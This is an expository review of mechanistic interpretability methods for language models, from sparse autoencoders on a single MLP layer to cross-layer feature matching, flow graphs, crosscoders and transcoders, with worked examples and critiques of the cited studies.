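# From Features in One Layer to an Account of a Whole Language Model

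## Features in one MLP layer, and what they leave unexplained (2023)

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and not written by hand. Researchers can inspect every weight, and every intermediate value that a prompt produces, without learning why the model gave one answer and not another. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain the model's behaviour by breaking the network into parts and working out what each one does and how they interact. Since 2023 they have become fairly good at finding understandable parts inside a single layer, but joining those parts into an account of a whole model has proved much harder.

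### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

Attention heads and MLP layers both add vectors to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. Within a head, the QK circuit (for "query" and "key") determines which earlier positions the head attends to, and the OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what it copies from them. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector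 it adds to the stream. The entries after the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. The function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron has no effect unless its input is positive.

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

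### Superposition

Individual neurons are mostly a poor choice of unit to study, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes this as the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning features to directions in activation space rather than to single neurons. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Features in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other a little, but if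 only a few are active at any moment, the interference stays small and the benefit of representing more features outweighs it.

Bricken and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, spent considerable time trying to train a model without superposition, then gave up. They trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the model predicts the next token perfectly in that case and has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so the polysemantic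 neuron gives better predictions. The team therefore left the model as it was and looked for features in it after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. Call the vector of neuron activations at one token x. An encoder matrix E and a decoder matrix D, with two bias vectors a and b, give

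f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Df + b

The entries of f are the feature activations. Each column dᵢ of D has length one and is the direction belonging to feature i, so the second line rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions. All the directions together form the dictionary. Training minimises, on average over many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction and the sum penalises activity, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. The activity penalty is essential. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, and without a penalty the autoencoder could simply pass its input through unchanged and teach nobody anything.

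Bricken and colleagues tried several more powerful methods for this kind of problem, but chose the SAE partly because it scales to large amounts of data. Their other reason was that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself has no means of using. An SAE's architecture resembles that of an MLP layer, so it can probably extract about the same features as the network can.

The critique *Methodological disaster zone* notes that the sparsity penalty always makes the reconstruction lossy in practice, and that even a perfect reconstruction at a fixed sparsity would not identify one set of features as the true one. Before the main result appeared, Anthropic's interpretability team had admitted a related doubt in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), writing that "we don't really know what a 'feature' is", although their research programme rested on the idea.

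### 512 neurons, 4,096 features

*Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, applied the method to about the smallest model that has the problem, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. The team trained the model on 100 billion tokens, then trained SAEs on about 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. It leaves out 168 that were never active on 100 million test examples and 292 that were active on fewer than one example in a million.

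One typical feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Subtracting the feature from the layer's activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron corresponds to the feature. Its direction has sizeable components on 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team trained a second model from a different random start, the dictionary for that model contained a very similar feature, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

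The authors picked that example because it is easy to check. To judge typical features, one of them scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the full range of activation strengths, since many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one concept if one inspects only their strongest examples. Scores went up to 14, with higher scores for confident, specific explanations that fitted both the texts that activate the unit and the tokens it promotes. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not form a hypothesis.

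That judgement came from one person, who was also an author of the paper. Automated tests also favoured features over neurons, though one showed a smaller gap. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron from example texts, then predicted its activity on new texts. Its predictions were significantly better for features. When Claude had to decide from the explanation alone whether a feature or neuron would promote a given token, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

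The SAE's features could have reflected structure in the training text rather than in the model. To test this, the team shuffled the entries of every weight matrix and trained a dictionary on the scrambled network. It yielded many features for single tokens and others that the team could not interpret. Another reason to trust the original features is that the SAE receives only the activations, not what the model does with them afterwards, so any orderly downstream effect has to come from the model.

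It is less certain how much of the layer the features cover. Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn against relying on such percentages because they expect a long tail of rare features, where each further gain takes more features than the last. There is also no fixed number of features. A dictionary of 512 features has one for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while the dictionary of 4,096 has three, one of them mostly for digits, and the next size up has many more.

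All of these tests start with observations of when a feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that this approach assumes every feature has a meaning. They infer a feature's role from the weights, then check it by removing the feature.

### Why one layer is the easy case

In a one-layer model the MLP is the last thing that happens before the output. A feature's direction passes through the MLP's output matrix W, the layer normalisation and the unembedding matrix U, and nothing else. Only the normalisation is not linear, and a fixed matrix N approximates it well enough. So each feature has a fixed vector of effects on the vocabulary, its logit weights:

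vᵢ = U N W dᵢ

The MLP's contribution to the logits is then roughly the sum of fᵢvᵢ over the active features, plus a constant and the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error. The list vᵢ is the same on every prompt, so it only needs to be computed once. For the Arabic feature, the list shows that the feature promotes Arabic characters. Most other tokens get small weights, which "Towards Monosemanticity" attributes to interference.

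This makes it possible to interpret each feature as a detector of some input or as an action on the output. The larger dictionaries contain over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Interpreting them as actions explains why a small network would use its capacity this way, since the features support different predictions of the next word. In mathematical prose, "the" tends to precede words like "denominator" and "remainder", while in a text on machine learning it tends to precede "dataset" or "classifier".

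The account is complete only on the output side. Bricken and colleagues learned what activates a feature mostly by looking at texts, rather than by deriving it from the attention layer and the MLP's input weights, which compute the feature's activation.

A commenter in the online discussion of the paper drew a distinction that makes this gap easier to see. "Understanding what the MLP is doing" can mean understanding the role of the whole MLP block in the network, or the role of the function that its neurons compute. Features work well for explaining the block as a whole, because for a given prompt one can list the active features, say which property of the text goes with each, and add up their effects on the logits. But one could say little about what a particular neuron contributed, because each neuron takes part in many unrelated features. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside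 Anthropic, replicated the result on another one-layer model and found that 92% of features were spread over more than ten neurons.

The commenter did not think this mattered much, because the rest of the network receives only the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. On this view the neurons are an implementation detail, and the added vector might be a better thing to decompose than the activations. *Some additional SAE thoughts*, by a researcher who had worked on an early SAE paper, raises the opposite concern. An MLP does its new computation in the nonlinearity, which acts on neurons one at a time. Understanding the layer requires understanding how that function acts on the data, which is hard to see when features are spread across many neurons. Both points seem right, but they concern different questions. Describing the block's output is enough to predict its effect on the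 logits, but it does not explain how the block turned one set of features into another, which is most of what there is to explain in a model with many layers.

### What depth takes away

The same feature in the tenth layer of a thirty-layer model would not have a fixed list of effects. It would still add a vector to the residual stream, and some of that vector would reach the output directly. The rest would act through later layers. It could change where attention heads attend or what they copy to other positions, and it could push MLP neurons over their thresholds or keep them below.

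A threshold in a later neuron is enough to make the same feature, at the same strength, have different effects in different prompts. Suppose the neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p comes from the feature and q from everything else, and let p be 0.6. If q is 0, the neuron outputs zero with or without the feature. If q is 0.7, the feature raises the output from 0 to 0.3, and if q is 2, from 1 to 1.6. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that in larger models, even the claim that stronger activations have larger effects rests on conjecture and heuristic argument, except for activations small enough to make the network behave almost linearly.

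SAEs carried over to bigger networks without much trouble. A later note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applied them to an 8-layer model, but left open whether features are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* extracted 16 million features from OpenAI's GPT-4, but all of them came from a single point about five-sixths of the way through the network.

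### Two meanings of "local"

People often call these results local, which can mean two things. A single-layer explanation covers one layer rather than the whole model, and a per-prompt explanation covers one output on one input. An explanation can have either limit without the other. The logit weights of the Arabic feature are single-layer but hold on every prompt. A trace of every feature in every layer that led to one answer would cover the whole model but still be per-prompt. Removing the Arabic feature while the model processes one sentence, and watching the predictions change, gives a result that is both single-layer and per-prompt.

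A global account would have to overcome both limits. It would describe how features in one layer produce features in the next, through attention as well as the MLPs, by rules that hold on any input. It would leave only a small part of the model's behaviour unexplained. It would have to follow the steps the model actually takes, since many different procedures can produce the same outputs. People would also have to be able to read it, so it could not be a list of a hundred million correct statements.

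### What the authors expected to go wrong

Bricken and colleagues were optimistic about scaling SAEs and saw it as largely an engineering problem, though an expensive one. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, an SAE with 100 times as many features would have about 20 billion parameters, and they acknowledged that training it could cost more than training the model being studied.

They wrote that even if SAEs fully solved superposition, "at least one other fundamental barrier" would remain, which was scaling the analysis itself to turn a mass of microscopic findings into an understanding of the whole. They considered handing this work to another AI but doubted that doing so would be fully satisfying. They also estimated that using a large model to check explanations of 100,000 features, by simulating the features on a single text of 4,096 tokens, would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at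 2023 prices.

Attention layers were another concern, since the reasons to expect superposition in MLP layers apply to them too. Anthropic had already published a small demonstration in its May notes, which the team asked readers to treat like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The team trained one-layer toy models on sequences containing planted patterns of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, predict C". They chose clashing patterns, in which several current tokens attend to the same earlier token but each requires a different prediction. One head cannot handle two of these without error, because its OV circuit carries no information about which token is attending. When there were more clashing patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads, so studying one of those heads by itself would have given a misleading picture of it. Bricken and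 colleagues wrote that, for full-sized models, nobody had yet established a clear example of similar methods extracting useful structure from attention layers.

Their last concern appears only as a suggestion for better algorithms, that training might encourage "sparsity in the interactions between learned features in different layers". The SAE's penalty limits how many features are active at once, but not how many features in the next layer each of them influences. Two layers with 4,096 features each have almost 17 million possible connections between them, and nothing in the 2023 method pushes any of those connections to zero.

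## Matching features between layers (2024–2026)

The simplest way to link layers is to train a dictionary at each layer, then look for features that correspond. This method assumes that every feature has a single counterpart in the next layer, which reduces the possible connections between two dictionaries from millions to a few thousand. Matching became much easier in 2024, when Google published SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model with 26 layers. Most SAEs used for matching reconstruct the residual stream rather than an MLP's neuron activations. Since all layers share this stream, researchers can directly compare feature directions at different layers.

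### Pairing features by direction

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, paired features one to one. An SAE's features come in arbitrary order, so feature 7 at layer 19 might correspond to feature 4,012 at layer 20. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i at one layer and eⱼ the direction of feature j at the next, the method chooses a partner p(i) for each feature so as to minimise

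Σ ‖dᵢ − eₚ₍ᵢ₎‖²

where no two features may share a partner. Standard algorithms solve this problem from the SAE weights alone, without running the model on any text. Residual vectors grow longer as they pass through the network, so the team first rescaled each direction by the feature's activation threshold, which improved the pairing.

A language model then compared automatically written descriptions of the paired features. Before layer 10, almost no pairs matched in meaning. After layer 10, the share of matching pairs rose, and features stayed recognisably similar for about five layers. The early failures may be partly due to the SAEs, because their sparsity varies between layers, with an average of 141 active features at layer 2, 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When the team chose SAEs with more even sparsity, the pairing predicted the next layer's residual vector much better.

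The team also used the pairs to skip layers. They computed the active features at one layer, swapped each for its partner at the next, and rebuilt the residual vector from the partners' directions. From layer 10 on, this made the model's predictions only slightly worse. However, skipping the layer and passing on the first SAE's reconstruction, with no pairing at all, worked at least as well. So the experiment mainly shows that a single middle or late layer changes the residual stream little, rather than that features pass through the layer intact.

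### Carried forward or computed

This is a general problem with treating similarity as evidence of mechanism. A transformer layer turns the residual vector x into x + a + m, where a comes from attention and m from the MLP. If x contains some feature's direction at strength 2, and neither a nor m has any component along it, the new vector also contains that direction at strength 2. An SAE trained on the new vectors will probably learn nearly the same feature, even though the layer did nothing to compute it.

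Searching for similar directions has a more serious problem when a layer computes a new feature from earlier ones. Suppose an MLP combines a feature for France with one for capital cities and writes a vector for Paris. The Paris direction need not resemble either of the other two, so the search misses the link.

The strongest matches seem to be mostly uninteresting. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares descriptions of features matched across layers, and finds a mean similarity of 0.682 for the most persistent pairs and 0.157 for the least persistent. The most persistent pairs were overwhelmingly features for single tokens, such as the names "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". The paper presents this as genuine continuity of meaning, and it probably is, but the current token's identity is in the residual stream from the start, so these matches only require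 that later layers don't remove it.

### Flow graphs

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, went some way towards separating the two cases. They used SAEs at four points around each layer of Gemma 2 2B: the incoming residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output and the outgoing stream. For each feature in the outgoing stream, they found the most similar feature at each of the other three points, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Several features could share a predecessor. The scores sort features into four classes:

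| Best match in incoming stream | Best match in MLP or attention output | Class |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Persisting ("translated") |
| High | High | Transformed ("processed") |
| Low | High | New ("newborn") |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

Repeating the search from layer to layer produces a flow graph, which traces where a feature may have come from in earlier layers. One graph starts from a layer-24 feature for particle physics. At layer 7, the corresponding feature has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature for datasets and classification, and 0.3 to an incoming-stream feature for dark matter detection. At layer 17, the scores are 0.79 for an MLP feature about gauge theories and 0.48 for the incoming stream. Laptev and colleagues class the layer-7 and layer-17 features as transformed. In one of their steering experiments, however, they end a flow graph where similarity to the incoming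 stream drops below 0.5. Both features would be new by that standard, so whether a concept counts as having persisted can depend on the cut-off.

When a feature is clearly new, the match identifies the component that wrote it, which pairing residual features cannot do. But the match does not identify the earlier features that the component used to compute it.

To see how often the matches held up on real text, the team took 250 samples from each of four datasets and picked five tokens per sample. For every active feature, they checked which of its three best matches were also active. The most common of the eight possible outcomes was that none of them were active. The team labelled this group "From nowhere" and suggested sporadic activations or matching errors as the cause. The same feature could fall into different groups, and one whose only active match was in the MLP had a 0.82 probability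 of also appearing in "From nowhere". In another model, Llama 3.1 8B, the outcomes were more evenly spread and attention matches were much more common, so the team suspected that they had trained their own attention SAEs for Gemma poorly.

A feature can lack a match in another layer because of how the SAEs were trained, even if it isn't new to the model. Two SAEs can learn different features even from identical data (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares dictionaries of equal size for the same model that allow different numbers of features to be active at once. The share of features that had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 was 76% with 512 features per dictionary, but only 50% with 32,768. Training choices alone can therefore leave half of a large dictionary unmatched, so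 a count of unmatched features between layers means little without a baseline of this kind.

### Removing and amplifying features along a flow

Laptev and colleagues also tested their links by intervention. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they subtracted a matched predecessor's contribution and checked whether the later feature switched off. Removing the best match worked much better than removing a random one of the five best, so the similarity scores carry causal information. When a feature had several active predecessors, though, they usually had to remove all of them to switch it off. Even then, in many cases the feature was about as likely to stay on as to switch off. They concluded that their method misses some causal dependencies.

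If a layer only carries a vector forward, subtracting it from the incoming stream also removes it from the outgoing stream. A successful removal therefore doesn't show whether the layer copied the feature. If it did, the link is causal, but there is no computation to explain.

The steering experiments have the same ambiguity, although their results are useful. The team had the model continue a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics while they suppressed features for scientific concepts. They began with ten features and used flow graphs to find related ones in other layers. GPT-4o mini scored the texts for topic and coherence. Weakening the related features in every layer up to a chosen one suppressed the topic better than weakening only the initial ten, and the outcome depended less on the exact strength used. Amplifying features across layers for themes such as weddings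 or religion usually made the theme stronger but sometimes made the text less coherent.

Flow graphs may also help explain odd side effects of amplifying a feature. Other researchers had noticed that when they amplified a layer-12 feature for mentions of London too strongly, the model wrote about fashion. The feature's flow graph leads back to fashion features in earlier layers. The London feature may have inherited something from them, or "London" may never have been a good label for it.

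### One dictionary for many layers

If many features are copies of one another, training a separate dictionary for each layer and then matching them is roundabout. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Each feature then has the same direction at every layer, and one can see which layers it is active at. They applied this method to two small open models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m.

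Across a billion tokens, many features were active at several layers, as the team expected, but on any single prompt most were active at only one. A typical feature's spread across layers changed little even when the team varied the dictionary's size more than a hundredfold.

The single-prompt result is hard to explain by simple copying, since a vector that the stream carries from layer 3 to layer 4 should activate the same feature at both. One possible reason is that the SAE allowed only 32 active features per vector in these analyses, so a feature can drop out when others become stronger. Another is that directions change slightly between layers, so a shared dictionary could use a different feature for the same content. Lawson and colleagues acknowledged assuming identical directions at every layer and suggested relaxing this assumption. They also found that residual vectors at adjacent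 layers are more alike in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and expected those models to share more features between layers.

Crosscoders drop the assumption of identical directions. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them in what they called a preliminary note from Anthropic. If xₗ is the activation vector at layer l, a crosscoder computes

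f = ReLU(Σ Eₗxₗ + a)

x̂ₗ = Dₗf + bₗ

where the sum runs over layers. Each feature has one activation for all the layers together but a separate direction at each. A concept that drifts as it moves through the model can therefore remain one feature, and a long chain of copies becomes a single item. A crosscoder can also find a concept that several layers represent jointly, which a single-layer dictionary could miss.

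However, f depends on all the layers at once, including the later ones, so one cannot tell from an active feature where it first appeared on that prompt or what produced it. Lawson and colleagues had first tried a similar design, which joined the vectors from all layers into one long input, but dropped it because they wanted to see features appear and disappear. Cross-layer transcoders later avoided the problem by having each feature read from only one layer.

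### Features that are active together

Co-activation, unlike similarity, can link features whose directions are unrelated. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma 2 2B on short prompts, for example about the capital of China, and kept the five most active features at each token in each layer. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. After discarding features active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, they treated each remaining connected group as a candidate module for a concept such as China or a relation such as "capital of".

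Two features can easily reach a correlation of 0.9 on a short prompt. If both are active only on the single token "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whether or not either affects the other.

The interventions are more convincing. Before any change, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After the team set the features in the China module to zero, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, so it was still naming capitals. The team then removed one module and amplified another, using differently worded prompts from those in which they had found the modules. They counted a success when the model gave the answer that fitted the new concept, the new relation or both:

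| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

With only the most influential feature from each module, the rates for country facts were 83%, 83% and 75%, so the other features contribute too. The poor results for verbs came largely from synonyms, antonyms and past tenses, which Deng and colleagues think attention heads may handle better. The verb modules were also less specific. Removing them reduced accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%, while removing translation modules left it unchanged.

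The search for groups is automatic, but the team chose by hand which groups stood for which concept. Feature descriptions were a poor guide. None of the descriptions in the groups from the prompts about Spain mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland.

These tests support the modules as groups, but not the links between features inside them. The team removed or amplified a module's features in all its layers at once, which would work equally well if each layer only passed on what it received from the one before. Eight of the ten country modules begin in the first layer, and the one for China spans nearly the whole model, as one would expect if much of it is the word's identity carried forward. The relation modules are more promising because those for country facts appear only from about the middle of the network, so the model must have computed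 them.

### From an inventory to a knowledge graph

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, proposed organising all of an SAE's features by co-activation. They ran Gemma on a biology textbook and kept the features that were more typical of it than of textbooks on history and geology. The link between two features is strong if both are active in a large share of the passages where at least one is. A language model then labels the links with short phrases.

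In the resulting graph, features from the same chapter lie close together. This is weaker evidence about the model than it might seem, partly because the filter already favoured features concentrated in particular chapters. Features for lungs and breathing would also co-occur in any text about respiration, regardless of how the model used them. In one misleading example from the paper, a feature described as "yellow" was linked to one for national parks because the sentences they shared were about Yellowstone.

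For this reason Winnicki and colleagues added a second graph, with directed links from features at layer 20 to features at layer 21. They built it using a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a later activation from an earlier one instead of rebuilding its own input. A link from feature A to feature B requires both to be active on the same token, along with a transcoder unit that reads from A's direction and writes towards B's. The strength of the link is the product of the unit's activation and its alignment with each feature, summed over units and tokens. The link at least identifies a route by which A could affect B, and the two directions need not be similar. They still call the graph "not a literal claim of unique causal structure", and say the most important extension of the method would be to derive links from attribution, which would measure how much A contributed to B.

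## Transcoders and the connections that pass through an MLP (2024)

Matching and co-activation don't explain how an MLP turns the features it receives into new ones. The obvious way to find out is to follow a feature's direction through the layer's weights and see which features it affects in the output, but the layer's nonlinearity makes this difficult with SAE features.

### A switch on every neuron

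Consider an SAE feature that adds direction d to the vector entering an MLP, and another that reads direction e from the vector coming out. Neuron k in the MLP reads direction uₖ and writes direction vₖ. If the first feature gets slightly stronger, the input to the second changes in proportion to

Σ gₖ (uₖ·d)(vₖ·e)

where the sum runs over all neurons, and gₖ is 1 if neuron k is on and 0 if it is off. The dot products depend only on weights, but the switches depend on everything else in the prompt. Suppose only two neurons matter, and their products are 1 and −0.8. With both on, the effect is 0.2. With only the first on it is 1, and with only the second on it is −0.8. So the first feature may promote the second in one sentence and suppress it in another.

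Real layers have far more switches. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that researchers often study, has 3,072 neurons in each MLP, and an SAE feature typically involves a great many of them. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) describe why this makes it hard to find circuits, meaning small sets of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers can either include all the neurons, which makes the circuits too large to understand, or hold the switches at their values on one prompt and learn little about other prompts.

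A third option is to ignore the switches and hope that the layer is roughly linear from one feature to another. *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* tried this on Pythia-70M. It used one SAE before an MLP and another after it, and learned a sparse set of direct connections between their features by gradient descent. A linear account fitted a large fraction of the features, but not all of them.

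### A sparse substitute for the layer

Transcoders avoid the problem by replacing the MLP. The idea had come up before, but two teams developed it for circuit analysis in 2024. One was Dunefsky and colleagues. The other, at Fudan University, published Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. If x is the vector an MLP receives and y the vector it adds to the residual stream, a transcoder computes

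f = ReLU(Ex + a)

ŷ = Df + b

and training minimises

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

A transcoder differs from an SAE mainly in its target, which is now y. Each feature i therefore reads from the MLP's input along the encoder vector eᵢ (a row of E) and writes to the MLP's output along the decoder vector dᵢ (a column of D). Because a single feature spans the nonlinearity, nobody has to trace its effect through the original neurons.

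A transcoder also has a ReLU between two matrices, and it usually has more units than the MLP. The ones Ge and colleagues trained for GPT-2 Small had 24,576 features per layer. They argue that a transcoder is still easier to analyze because the sparsity penalty makes its units interpretable. In the original layer, a feature has to pass through thousands of polysemantic neurons, each with its own threshold. In the transcoder, each threshold belongs to one feature. Only about 20 to 95 features were active per token, depending on the layer.

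### The virtual weight

The other advantage is that connections between transcoders at different layers split into two factors. Suppose feature i in an earlier layer has activation fᵢ. It adds fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. A later feature j has activation

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ·x + aⱼ)

Since x is a sum of contributions, eⱼ·x is also a sum, and the part that comes directly from feature i is

fᵢ × (dᵢ·eⱼ)

The first factor is the source's activation, which changes from token to token. The second is the virtual weight, which depends only on the two transcoders, so it is the same for every input.

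For example, suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the source feature's decoder vector is (1, 0.5), and the later feature's encoder vector is (0.8, −0.2). The virtual weight is 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.7. If the source feature has an activation of 2, it contributes 1.4 to the later feature's input. If the later feature's bias and all other contributions add up to −1, its activation is 0.4. If they add up to −2, its activation is zero, even though the virtual weight is still 0.7.

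Ge and colleagues call this "edge invariance". They argue that if a feature's main contributor is active in a new text, one can largely expect the feature to be active there too, unless other features now inhibit it. One can't rely on this for SAE features on either side of an MLP, because the strength of the link between them can change with the prompt.

The formula leaves out the layer normalisation before each MLP. Its scale depends on the prompt but is the same for all contributions at a given token, so their relative sizes don't change.

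Attention is a larger complication. Dunefsky and colleagues write the contribution from an earlier token s, through one attention head, as

(attention from the current token to s) × (eⱼ·Wxₛ)

where xₛ is the residual vector at s and W is the head's OV matrix. If xₛ contains a feature's decoder vector dᵢ, the fixed part of that connection is eⱼ·Wdᵢ, which one can calculate from weights. But the amount of attention depends on the prompt, and the formula takes it as given. By applying both formulas repeatedly, researchers can trace a feature back through earlier features and heads to the tokens of a prompt. The trace shows what each head copied but not why it attended to that token.

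### Nine features, without reading the text

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found that the transcoders performed at least as well as SAEs on sparsity and on preserving the model's predictions. They judged 41 out of 50 transcoder features to be interpretable, compared with 38 out of 50 SAE features. That difference is too small to favour either method, but it suggests that the simpler connections did not make the features harder to understand.

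The team then tested whether they could tell what a feature does from its connections alone. In nine blind case studies, they tried to work out what activated a feature without reading any of the texts that activated it. They could inspect weights and trace contributions on individual prompts, but they could not see the words. Afterwards they compared each guess with the texts. Five guesses were right, two were mostly right and two were wrong. One of the right guesses was that a feature responds to semicolons in academic citations.

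This is a better test than explaining a feature after seeing its examples, because a plausible story is easy to find for almost any set of connections. However, nine is a small sample, and because the rules allowed traces on individual prompts, the successes don't show that virtual weights are enough by themselves.

Dunefsky and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence saying that a war lasted from 1737 to "17". The model tends to complete the second year with a number above 37. Earlier work had identified the MLP in layer 10 as important to this behaviour and examined its neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues instead traced transcoder features in that layer back through attention heads to the starting year. They found features that are active for a range of starting years and promote later years, so the layer seems to compare the years using several features with overlapping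 ranges.

### A linear graph for each prompt

Ge and colleagues built a graph of a whole model, GPT-2 Small, using SAEs for the token embeddings and attention outputs and transcoders for the MLPs. Once a prompt has fixed the attention pattern, every active feature is a weighted sum of the features that feed into it. They call this a linear computation graph, though each feature still has a ReLU that can set it to zero.

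To find the features responsible for an output, they worked backwards from it. A feature's attribution score is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with it. Their method, "hierarchical attribution", removed each low-scoring feature as soon as they reached it, so it added nothing to the scores of earlier features, whereas standard methods calculate all the scores before discarding the low ones. Hierarchical attribution recovered more of the model's output for a given number of features. They also proved that the target's activation equals the sum of the scores at the start of the graph, so they could measure how much a circuit explained without running the model again.

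Their title uses "local" and "global" in yet another sense, to describe where a circuit ends. A local circuit ends at a feature inside the model, and a global, or end-to-end, circuit ends at the logits. Both kinds of circuit are specific to a prompt, because the graph depends on which features were active and where the heads attended.

The team used the template "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4" to study a local circuit that explains a layer-1 attention feature active inside square brackets. At the first tokens inside the brackets, a feature for "[" supplied 104% of the activation, which is possible because other contributions were negative. At the "3", after the inner bracket had closed, it supplied 314%, but a feature for "]" cancelled much of that. Most of the contribution from "[" came through a single attention head.

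Their end-to-end example starts from the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Researchers had previously explained this behaviour in terms of attention heads, and their explanation was the same whichever name came first. Ge and colleagues found the same heads in both versions, but the features were completely different. If "Mary" comes second, a feature marks it as the name after "and", and the model uses this at the last token to retrieve it. If "Mary" comes first, the model relies on a feature that GPT-4 described as marking people or objects likely to be the text's main topic.

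These graphs leave out whatever the dictionaries failed to reconstruct, because Ge and colleagues could not interpret the reconstruction errors and removed them before searching for circuits. The transcoders explained between 73% and 94% of the variance in MLP outputs. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are specific to certain inputs and might not generalise, and left more general circuits for future work.

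### Descriptions from weights

Virtual weights don't depend on the prompt, so in principle one could read them without running the model on any text. In practice this is difficult because two transcoders with 24,576 features each have about 600 million virtual weights between them, most of which don't correspond to anything the model does.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, assumed that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the others. Their method, WeightLens, has three steps:

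1. Multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens with exceptionally strong connections.
2. Calculate the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keep the exceptionally strong ones, and add the tokens that describe those features to the list.
3. Run each candidate token through the model on its own, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

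The tokens that remain become the feature's description. The third step does require running the model, but the method needs no text dataset and no second language model to write explanations.

WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. On a sample of about 250 features per layer in Gemma, the descriptions were about as clear as those based on strongly activating texts, or clearer. But they were less complete, because many features also respond to contexts that a list of tokens can't capture.

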